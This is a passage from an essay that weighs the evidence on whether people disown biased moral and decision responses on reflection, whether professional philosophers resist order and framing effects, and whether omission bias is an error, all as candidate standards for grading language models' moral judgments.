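The statistician Leonard Savage held that outcomes common to both options should not affect a choice. On this view, tickets 12 to 100 can be ignored in both problems, which makes them identical. Savage himself chose inconsistently when Allais gave him such problems in 1952. He later changed his choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought Savage's original choices were reasonable.

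In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented the dispute to 29 people. Those who had violated the principle read an argument for it, those who had followed it read Allais's argument against it, and everyone chose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but a recent replication with 147 participants and real payments had a similar result. About 41% violated the principle before reading an argument, and about 41% did so afterwards.

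Those totals don't show how many people switched. Of the 60 people who began by violating the principle, 32 followed it after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who began by following it, 33 abandoned it after reading the case against it. Many people therefore disowned their first response, but they switched in both directions, and the argument each person read had considerable influence.

Mongin (2017) recommends that decision theorists consider reviving methods from the 1970s that drew out people's reasons for their choices and used those reasons to judge whether the choices were rational.

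### Choosing the rule first

People may accept an experimenter's argument partly because of the experimenter's authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided this problem by confronting people with rules they had chosen themselves. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six standard rules of rational choice and the opposite of each. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, while its opposite would give that person C rather than A. Participants who selected a rule agreed that the researchers could use it to pick a lottery for them, with up to $30 at stake.

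On average, about 85% of participants selected each standard rule and about 10% selected each opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Those who had selected a rule broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. In this study, then, people's answers did not show which rules they accepted. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer people's standards from their answers, as the human reference standard does.

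Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, using only the independence rule, which is closely related to Savage's principle. The table shows what people did, as a percentage of conflicts:

| Rule they had selected and broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
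|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. But in the laboratory, people also changed their choices to fit an absurd opposite rule in 20% of conflicts, so some of the 47% probably comes from a wish to be, or look, consistent rather than from agreement with the original rule. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite, so the revisions for that rule are not evidence that people had recognized a mistake.

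Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People corrected their choices reliably more often for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases out of six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule requires someone who picks A from three options to keep picking A when one of the rejected options is removed. The researchers then tested this rule on 451 new participants online. People who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite.

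The difference is clear, but 21% is a low rate of disavowal for a rule that 78% of participants had selected. And 51% had selected the opposite rule, so at least 29% had selected both. Agreeing to an abstract rule on a screen is weak evidence that someone accepts it.

Bayle and colleagues conclude that people reject independence rather than break it by mistake. They also suggest that some rules are too complicated for people to notice when they have broken them, which would explain the same data without people rejecting the rule. A nonsignificant difference between a rule and its opposite also doesn't always count against the rule. Participants fixed 79% of their violations of the simplest rule, that someone who chooses A over B should do so every time, but the comparison with its opposite was not significant, at least partly because so few people had selected the opposite. *Axiom Preferences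 and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that people deliberately keep some violations because they regard them as rational, in which case the rule may be the wrong standard.

### Moral responses that people might disown

Lottery choices are a convenient test because the rules are precise. Researchers have tested moral judgments this way less often, and the best-known studies don't ask people whether they reject their own judgments.

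In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic came close to testing whether people disown their own response on reflection. People tend to give more to a single named victim than to a large number described by statistics, a pattern known as the identifiable-victim effect. The researchers taught some participants about this effect before inviting them to donate money they had just earned. Those participants gave less to the named child than untaught participants did, but no more to the statistical victims. If the lesson made donors see their sympathy as a bias, they corrected it by becoming less generous overall, though they could equally have given more to the statistical victims.

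The taught and untaught donors were different people, so nobody in this comparison disowned a gift they had already made. A lecture about research may also just dampen feeling. The result may not be robust either, since a large replication attempt by Maier, Wong and Feldman did not find the identifiable-victim effect, so there was no effect for the lesson to correct.

The most direct case for disavowal comes from the kidney project that Sinnott-Armstrong has worked on. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to use people's moral judgments to break ties when a computer matches donors with patients. They point out that people often discriminate by race or gender even though they think this is wrong and would not want a machine to do the same. A machine that faithfully copied people's choices would therefore do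 what those people think it should not.

As a remedy, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to each list four features that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed only in age, drinking habits and an unrelated history of skin cancer. Because the descriptions left out race, the system could not learn to use it, though Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that subtler biases could still get in. They also did not test whether participants would disown their choices after learning that race had swayed them. Their remark about bias is plausible, but they assumed it when designing the study and did not test it.

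In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to prompt reflection. Suppose a woman thinks it would be bad to make everyone slightly more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would also be bad to make everyone slightly less intelligent. If she says yes, she implies that the current level is at or near the best possible, and they think she should explain why. If she can't, they suspect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things are. She may have a good explanation, for instance that any large change carries risks. But the test measures whether she can defend her view, and someone who is bad at arguing could fail it and still hold their view after reflection.

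In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked participants what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected by a dilemma they would be. In the footbridge case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the man on the bridge is pushed and a one-in-six chance if he is not. Participants who had done this exercise were then more likely to approve of sacrificing one person for several when they judged the ordinary version of the dilemma.

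The veil removes one suspect influence, the temptation to favor one's own position. But it also makes the question about a person's own odds of survival. A deontologist will say that this hides her reason for not pushing the stranger, which is that pushing him uses him as a means. So a change of verdict after the exercise may show that people had been partial, or that the exercise hid something they care about. The study compared people who had done the exercise with people who had not, so it does not show whether anyone would have disowned an earlier verdict.

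### A protocol

None of these studies does everything the proposal requires, but their designs can be combined. To test for reflective disavowal of a moral response, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Each person judges two versions of a case that the researchers believe are equivalent. The versions come in random order, with unrelated questions in between.
2. Before seeing her answers again, she says whether the difference between the versions should affect the verdict.
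3. The researchers show her both answers together and explain how the versions differ.
4. She can change either answer or leave both alone, and every option takes the same effort.
5. A comparison group goes through the same steps with two cases that differ in a way nearly everyone considers relevant.
6. Some weeks later, everyone judges a new pair.

Suppose 100 people take part, the questions are yes/no, and 60 people answer the two versions differently. When they see both answers, 45 of the 60 revise one of them and 15 keep both. Of the 45 who revise, 30 settle on "permissible" for both versions and 15 on "wrong".

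Three-quarters of the inconsistent participants, 45 people, have disowned one of their answers. The researchers no longer have to argue that the versions are equivalent in these cases, because the participants have accepted it. The 15 who kept both answers are harder to interpret. They may see a relevant difference that the researchers missed, they may think either answer is acceptable, or they may have stopped paying attention. Their answers in step 2 would help distinguish these explanations.

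The result does not show which verdict is right. If the same verdict is right for both versions of a case, each of the 60 people began with one right answer and one wrong one, for a total of 60 wrong answers. The 15 who did not revise their verdicts still have one wrong answer each. If "permissible" is right, the 15 who settled on "wrong" have two wrong answers each, and the total falls to 45. If "wrong" is right, the 30 who settled on "permissible" have two each, and the total rises to 75. Reflection made people's verdicts more consistent either way, but less accurate overall if "wrong" is right.

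The two-to-one split is some evidence about what people think on reflection. If the 45 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But the split leaves out the 40 people who were consistent from the start. If 28 of them had said "wrong" and 12 "permissible", the 85 people who ended up consistent would divide 43 to 42 in favor of "wrong".

Suppose a language model answers "wrong" to both versions. It avoids an inconsistency that 45 people disowned, so by their own standards it does better than they did in that respect. But 30 of those 45 think its verdict on the case is mistaken. A defender of the bias-freedom standard can therefore cite those 30 in support of the model's consistency, but not its answer.

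### When disavowal misleads

Step 5 includes a comparison group because some people will revise any answer the researchers draw attention to. Suppose a third of the inconsistent people in that group also change an answer, even though the two cases they judged really do differ. Then about 20 of the 60 people in the main group might have revised anyway, so only about 25 of the 45 revisions are good evidence that people reject the influence in question.

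Fatigue has the opposite effect. In a version of the lottery experiment where participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Nielsen and Rehbeck think the attention and effort required explain some of this. Participants who leave a conflict unresolved at the end of a long session therefore do not necessarily endorse their original choices.

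People can also sincerely defend a verdict that was never theirs. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), a study of "choice blindness". Participants rated statements in a survey of moral opinions, and a hidden mechanism in the survey form then reversed the meaning of two of them. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. So a participant's explanation of her revised verdict is poor evidence of why she revised it. Giving the same verdict on a new pair weeks later is better evidence that she means it.

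Even stable and sincere disavowal can be a mistake. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels sympathy for Jim and helps him escape from slavery, then reproaches himself because the morality he grew up with treats this as stealing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the case famous in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck sees that sympathy led him to help Jim, and he disowns it. The disavowal test therefore counts his sympathy as a bias, but most readers think it was the best thing about his judgment.

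The opposite problem arises when people are happy to keep a bias. In the kidney survey, 80 responses named age as a factor the policy should consider, and 10 named it as one the policy should ignore. The researchers had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised both numbers. The second group of participants chose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included such a patient, but a 70-year-old with the same description in only 56%. The participants' approval of this preference will not persuade someone who thinks it is unjust discrimination. To call it a bias, she needs a moral standard that does not depend on what they accept.

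Disavowal is therefore best treated as evidence that a response is a mistake by the person's own standards. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the reflection, which there is no neutral way to measure. Defining good reflection as what careful thinkers do would not show whether to keep the independence rule, because they do not all revise in the same direction. In the online lottery study, participants also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with the rule, those with below-average scores changed their choices more often than they dropped the rule (36% to 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%).

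Researchers also cannot assume that more reflection or expertise will help, since asking philosophers to reflect did not reduce their framing effects. Someone has to decide how long people should think, which arguments they should read and whether they should imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance, and that choice becomes political when the results determine how a public system behaves. In the replication of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, more than a third of the people on each side changed their minds after reading a single short argument. Whoever selects the arguments will have some control over which responses people disown.

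## Order and framing effects in professional philosophers

Researchers who distrust a crowd's moral verdicts could score language models against experts instead. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates because they study cases like the footbridge dilemma professionally. If order and wording do not affect their verdicts, those verdicts would be a better standard than the crowd's.

Many philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence for moral theories, but psychologists found that irrelevant factors influence such intuitions. Nearly all the participants in those experiments had no training in philosophy, and several philosophers replied that professionals are less susceptible. This argument became known as the expertise defense after Weinberg and his coauthors (2010) discussed it under that name. Rini (2015) illustrates it in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* by pointing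 out that nobody distrusts mathematicians just because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series.

Weinberg and his coauthors doubted that philosophical training provides the kind of feedback that produces expertise. Philosophers who misjudge the footbridge case never find out they were wrong, as weather forecasters soon do after a bad prediction. Both sides agreed that only experiments on philosophers could settle the question.

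### The first large test

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The philosophers had graduate degrees in philosophy and came mostly from well-ranked departments. They included 91 philosophy PhDs who specialized in ethics or considered themselves competent in it.

Participants rated acts on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The researchers presented the acts in pairs and varied which act people saw first. One pair was the switch and the footbridge push, which differ under the doctrine of double effect. Another pair concerned moral luck, the question of whether chance outcomes affect how much blame a person deserves. In it, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. A third pair contrasted acting with failing to act, as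 when someone snatches away a drowning person's life vest or does not offer him one.

The table shows how many people gave the switch and the push the same rating:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order effect was 15 percentage points for non-academics and 19 for philosophers, a difference Schwitzgebel (2011) describes as well within chance. Order mostly changed ratings of the switch. People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch harshly too, but people who had just approved of the switch still condemned the push. Order effects in the moral luck and action-omission cases were also about as large in philosophers as in everyone else.

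At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. The answer "worse" agrees with the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who had seen the switch case first answered "worse", compared with 46% of those who had seen the push case first. When the researchers also ordered the moral luck cases to encourage the same tendency, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among the ethics PhDs, it was 62% against 29%.

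Schwitzgebel thinks that order influenced philosophers' verdicts on the cases, and that they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. Adjusting principles to fit judgments about cases is part of the search for reflective equilibrium, so they may not have been reasoning badly. But this method can turn a distorted judgment about a case into a distorted theory. Non-philosophers' answers to the double-effect question did not shift in this way, perhaps because many of them did not connect the abstract question with the earlier cases. Philosophers' views on the moral luck principle also shifted with order, but those on the action-omission principle did not.

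### Reflection, familiarity and stable opinions

The 2012 participants may have answered too quickly, or had no settled view. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested both explanations on 497 new participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to different wordings. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after finishing each case before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others.

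Everyone rated the switch case and either the push or the trapdoor version. Across the whole sample, 24% rated the push and the switch the same when the switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. For the trapdoor and the switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Time to reflect made people less likely to rate the two acts the same, but did not detectably reduce the effect of order. Philosophers were not detectably less affected than other academics, although there was a weak trend in that direction.

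The next cases were new versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers answering their first question of this kind, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly larger for philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance.

Of the philosophers, 77% were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. None of these subgroups showed smaller effects. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the trolley cases the same when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second, a larger shift than among the other philosophers (42% to 52%). The subgroups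 were small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The 2012 shift in general principles did not recur in 2015. Philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect about equally often in both orders, 59% when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. But the 2015 questionnaire differed from the earlier one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original ones. That sample is too small to rule out a shift as large as the one in 2012. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects their general principles.

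Rini objects on different grounds that philosophers with settled views on these cases should have reported them from memory, so order should not have mattered. Peter Singer, for example, has given the same answer about drowning children for decades, and no one who asks him expects him to work out a new one. She suspects that the effects came from philosophers who had no settled view, and who may not rely on these intuitions in their work. Buckwalter, in *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, replies that Rini gives no evidence for her argument's empirical premises.

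The finding about stable opinions counts against Rini's explanation. But in the comments on a blog post by Schwitzgebel (2015), she pointed out that professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable. This is a reasonable defense of philosophers who do have stable views, but it doesn't help anyone choose a panel to grade a model, because asking philosophers whether their views are stable would not identify the ones whose views are.

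### Other biases and later studies

In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether moral verdicts depend on who performs the act. In one case, a captain will execute twenty captives unless a visitor agrees to shoot one of them. Among undergraduates, 19% thought they would be obliged to shoot if they were the visitor, and 53% thought a visitor named Jim would be. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, as 36% thought they would be obliged to shoot and 9% thought Jim would be. In a trolley case, 89% of philosophers thought it would be permissible to throw the switch themselves, and 64% thought it would be permissible for a man named John to do so.

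Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's without being better. Their samples were small, with 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers in the first experiment and 49 philosophers in the second. A later team that included Tobia and Stich replicated the result. But in a much more sensitive test, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found no such effect in philosophers or laypeople, and another replication also failed. The effect is probably not a real bias in either group, so these experiments are weak evidence against the expertise defense.

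Horvath and Wiegmann tested four other framing effects. In one case, Carl can make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Some participants read that the swimmers would be saved as a result, and others that the fisherman would be killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's agreement that Carl should do it, but not moral philosophers'. In a version of the disease problem, both groups showed a clear effect. Across all five cases, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

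The shark case is the best evidence here that expertise helps, but the evidence is not strong. Wiegmann acknowledged that the effect on laypeople would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, though he expected it to replicate. An effect can also be significant in one group and not in another even if it is about the same size in both. Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can predict which ones without running the experiment.

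Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish the usual defense of philosophical expertise, that experts are immune to irrelevant influences, from another, that they are better informed. A study by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022), gives some support to the second, finding that philosophers were better than psychology students at using conceptual information. Philosophers could understand a case better than other people do and still be influenced by its wording.

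Training may also change people's answers without making them better judges. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel (2023), in *The influence of philosophical training on the evaluation of philosophical cases*, followed undergraduates over time to see whether studying philosophy improved their intuitions. In an excerpt published by Daily Nous as *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023), they say the significant difference between philosophers and other people is that philosophers accept the "standard" interpretation of certain thought experiments. The participants were students, so the study does not show what decades of professional work might do. But if philosophers agree partly because of what their teachers told them, their agreement is weaker evidence that the shared answer is right.

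### How unstable are the verdicts?

In these experiments, different people saw the two versions, so the results don't show directly how many individuals would change their answers. They do set limits. If a share $p$ of one group gives some answer to the first version and a share $q$ of a comparable group gives it to the second, the share $f$ who would answer differently if they got the other version must satisfy

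$$|p-q| \le f \le \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q)$$

When philosophers compared the switch and the push in 2012, at least 19% and at most 73% would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. The lower figure is close to the 20% implied by an estimate Kumar and May cite, that about 80% of people's moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes. For the disease problem, at least 47% of philosophers would have answered differently under the other framing.

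Suppose one of the two disease programs is the right choice. The philosophers chose the gamble 79% of the time under one wording and 32% under the other, an average of 55.5%. They were therefore right 55.5% of the time if the gamble is correct and 44.5% of the time if the certain option is, which is about as well as they would have done by tossing a coin. (If both options are acceptable, there is no single correct answer to grade a model against.)

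The disease problem shows an unusually large framing effect. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgments. When different people read the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means that a random reader of one wording gives a higher rating than a random reader of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. The effect of order on ratings of the switch case in the 2015 study was larger, at 0.62, or about 67%.

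Order and framing effects in philosophers don't show that moral intuitions in general are unreliable. Wording usually has little influence, and even in the trolley experiments most philosophers may have been unaffected. Schwitzgebel accepts this, but points out that someone unaffected by order may be susceptible to something else. He also thinks a 20% chance that a view is unstable is worrying when an argument combines several such views. If an argument needs five independent judgments and each has an 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is about 33%.

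### Learning from the first case

A change of verdict can also be reasonable if someone learned something from the first case. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, whose critique Schwitzgebel summarizes, distinguish "updating effects" from "genuine ordering effects". Researchers who record a verdict after each case may be measuring updating, since people who have seen one case have different information from people who have seen none. Genuine ordering effects appear when everyone answers after seeing all the cases. Even these can be reasonable when the order itself is informative, as when a smile turns into a frown.

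Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to have learned anything from a brief questionnaire that would justify changing their view of such familiar cases. He adds that the researchers asked about double effect at the end, so the 2012 shift was a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. But the 2015 study did not reproduce that shift, and its participants rated the individual trolley cases as they went along, so updating could still explain some of the order effects on those ratings.

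It is less plausible for the disease problem, because the gap of 47 percentage points appeared on the first such question, before anyone had seen the other wording. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts on framing effects presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the wording affected them no less.

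Whether people learn anything from the push case depends on why it affects their view of the switch case. One theory is that the aversion it provokes lingers into the next case, which would be a distortion. Another is that it draws attention to the death that throwing the switch also causes. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tested these theories on people recruited online. They replicated the usual effect and found a weaker one when the trapdoor replaced the push, which suggests that the effect does not require strong emotion. The death is relevant, but every version of the switch case states it, so a careful reader should not need a reminder.

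A different experiment could separate learning from distortion. Suppose 70% of people approve of the switch when they see it first, but only 50% do when they have just seen the push. The researchers could then show everyone both cases and let them revise both answers. If people learned something about the switch from the push, approval among those who saw the switch first should also fall to about 50%, and approval in both groups should still be near 50% some weeks later. If the gap persists after both groups have seen both cases, learning is a poor explanation for it. If approval in both groups later returns to 70%, the push probably had only a temporary influence.

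The 2015 study gives some evidence against the explanation that order effects come from learning from earlier cases. Order effects persisted even when people were told to imagine other versions of each case before answering, which should have reduced the effects for anyone who could work out the lesson alone. However, people may not have done this during the short delay.

### Philosophers as an answer key

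Grading a model against the majority view of philosophers instead of lay people would still reward framing effects. Going by the 2015 figures, the answer key for the disease problem would favor the gamble when the question mentions deaths and the certain option when it mentions lives saved. A model that gave the same answer to both wordings would score one out of two, while a model that copied the philosophers' framing effect would score two.

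Researchers could reduce the influence of order and framing on the standard by randomly assigning philosophers to different versions of each question and using the majority verdict only when it is the same in every version. This would exclude the disease problem, because its majority verdict changes with the wording. It would keep the view that the switch and push versions of the trolley problem deserve the same rating, which 54% of philosophers in the 2012 study held in one order and 73% in the other. But a 54% majority is weak support for marking a model wrong, so the researchers should also publish the split. The procedure also can't detect a mistake that most philosophers make in every version.

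Rini distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Even if philosophers are no less prone to order effects than other people, they may be better at recognizing unreliable judgments and setting them aside. Researchers could test this by running the protocol for reflective disavowal on both philosophers and laypeople. The verdicts philosophers stood by would probably be a better reference standard than their first answers.

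## Whether preferring inaction is a bias

Philosophers who agree that reading order should not affect a moral verdict still disagree about whether it matters if a harm results from acting or from failing to act. Psychologists call the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions "omission bias", which implies that the distinction is morally irrelevant.

### The vaccination experiments

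In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest death rate from side effects at which they thought the government should still require the vaccine. The vaccine saves lives overall if it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000, yet only 9% of students would accept a rate of 9 or more, and 23% would accept no deaths.

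Making the vaccine five times as expensive had no effect on the answers, but changing who would die had a large effect. When the researchers said the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, the share of participants willing to accept a rate of 9 rose to 47%.

In a second experiment, 24 students considered several versions of the problem, both for a child of their own and for a law covering all children. The table shows the average number of deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children that they would accept:

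| Version | Own child | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects can kill | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| No side effects, but the vaccine sometimes fails | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Side effects kill only children in a risk group that no available test can identify | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a chemical explanation of the risk | 3.2 | 3.1 |

A parent who cared only about her child's chance of survival would give the same answer in every row. The lower figures in the last two rows are the clearest sign of a mistake, because a risk group that nobody can identify does not make the vaccine more dangerous overall. The higher figures for a vaccine that sometimes fails are easier to defend, because a child who dies after such a vaccination dies of the disease. The parent has failed to prevent the death but has not caused it.

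Another 40 students said how many children the disease would have to kill before they would vaccinate their own child. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000, their average answer was 2,584. A few very high answers can inflate an average, so the typical answer was probably lower.

### Harm with the same intention

Acts often reveal a worse intention than omissions do, which would be a good reason to judge them more harshly. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tried to rule out this reason by keeping the intention the same. In one of their stories, John wants Ivan, his opponent in a tennis final, to fall ill, and he knows that Ivan is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's house dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Ivan orders it. Of 57 students, 65% rated silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing,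 and only one rated it as more immoral.

In a follow-up, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. This time 33 of 36 students said that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still judged speaking to be worse, and none judged silence to be worse. So the pattern survives when people agree about the intention, though it was less common here. (The follow-up also differed in other ways, such as not telling students how the match ended.)

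Spranca and his colleagues also asked 48 people to choose between a treatment with a 15% chance of permanent brain damage and doing nothing, which carried a 20% chance. In 13% of comparisons, people rated doing nothing as better. When the researchers swapped the two risks, people rated the more dangerous treatment as better in only 2%. Participants favored inaction whether they imagined themselves as a doctor, a public health official or the patient.

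Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis story and another from the same experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. Each person read only one ending of each story, with either a harmful act or a harmful omission. The act received higher immorality ratings than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other. But participants also thought the act was more intentional, so some of the difference may come from what they believed about the person's intentions.

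*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone rating a harmful act is harsher than someone rating the matching omission about 62% of the time (54% to 71% across the interval), compared with 50% if the distinction had no influence. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections.

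The evidence about vaccination is more contested. Connolly and Reb (2003) challenged it in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. One of their objections, as Jamison and colleagues summarize it, is that naming a tolerable death rate is too complicated a task. A simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might give different results. This is a good reason not to take the figures in the table literally, but it does not apply to the tennis story, which involves no such calculation.

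### The case that it is an error

To defend calling the preference for inaction a bias, Ritov and Baron use a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, where chance decides who is in each group. Each person is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. Similarly, if a vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000 but 10 in 10,000 die without it, a parent who refuses it doubles her child's risk of death.

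Some students said they would feel more responsible if the vaccine killed their child than if the disease did, and one added "sounds strange, I know". Ritov and Baron consider it a kind of selfishness to refuse the vaccine for this reason, because the parent avoids regret while the child bears the risk.

Others have challenged the distinction between acts and omissions itself. Spranca and colleagues report that Jonathan Bennett held that the two differ mainly in how many ways there are of doing each. John has only a few ways of getting Ivan to choose the dressing, but countless ways of failing to warn him. Bennett thought that this number could not matter morally. Singer has suggested that the distinction is popular because it lets people feel innocent of suffering they could easily prevent.

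The argument about what everyone would want is powerful, but it also supports conclusions most people reject. *The Survival Lottery* (1975), by the philosopher John Harris, imagines a scheme that kills healthy people at random and uses the organs of each to save two or more patients. Everyone's chance of a long life goes up, so everyone seems to have the same reason to want the lottery. Someone who rejects it must explain why it is still right to kill the five. The argument is much more convincing for a parent vaccinating her own child, because the same child faces both risks and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else.

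Spranca and his colleagues allow that omission bias is "not necessarily an error", because people might judge better overall by always distinguishing acts from omissions than by trying to work out consequences. They could not think of a plausible reason why this would be true, but Gigerenzer's defense of simple rules suggests one: people are often bad at predicting consequences.

### The case that it tracks a real distinction

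In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. They may leave behind one person who needs help elsewhere, but they may not drive over one person who is trapped on the road. In both cases one person dies and five live. Foot explained that the rescuers let an existing danger take its course in the first case and create a new one in the second. She thought that our right not to be harmed is generally stronger than our right to be helped.

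Ritov and Baron object that arguments for the distinction depend on intuitions about cases, when the question is whether those intuitions are correct. That is a fair reply to Foot's example on its own, but other philosophers have given reasons for the distinction. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that a person's body and life are truly his own only if his say over what others do to them can outweigh other people's greater needs. In *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), Fiona Woollard added that they would not be his own either if he always had to give them up to protect others. On her view, we need both a rule against doing harm and permission to allow some harm. Consequentialists can reject this idea of ownership, but they have to argue against it rather than simply dismiss an intuition.

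This defense covers only some of the experimental results. It gives a patient choosing for herself no reason to prefer a 20% risk of brain damage to a 15% risk. It may explain why John's recommendation is worse than his silence, but it does not make his silence acceptable, because John would lose only an unfair advantage by warning Ivan.

Legal liability can also encourage inaction. Ritov and Baron report that in 1987, the only American manufacturer of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the vaccine's price for legal claims. Courts had held the maker of the Sabin polio vaccine liable because it occasionally causes polio. Nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine, although that vaccine sometimes fails to prevent polio and was less safe overall. Liability therefore gives a company a reason not to make a vaccine, even if children would be better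 off with it.

Uncertainty is a better reason for caution. The students had to accept the death rates they were given, whereas a real parent may doubt them. If she waits, she may still be able to vaccinate next month, but she can never undo a vaccination. These doubts should affect her estimate of each risk, but if vaccination still looks safer after that, they are no longer a reason to refuse.

### How "no" twice can be consistent

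In the OMIT test's deer example, a driver has hit a deer. In one version, her friend will kill it only if she tells him to. In the other, he will kill it unless she stops him. The test counts answering "no" both times, to telling him and to stopping him, as omission bias. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally superior. But calling two "no" answers biased assumes that a consistent judge will favor the same outcome both times.

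Suppose the driver believes that the deer would be better off dead, but also that it is wrong to kill an animal or to have someone kill one for her. She could reason as follows:

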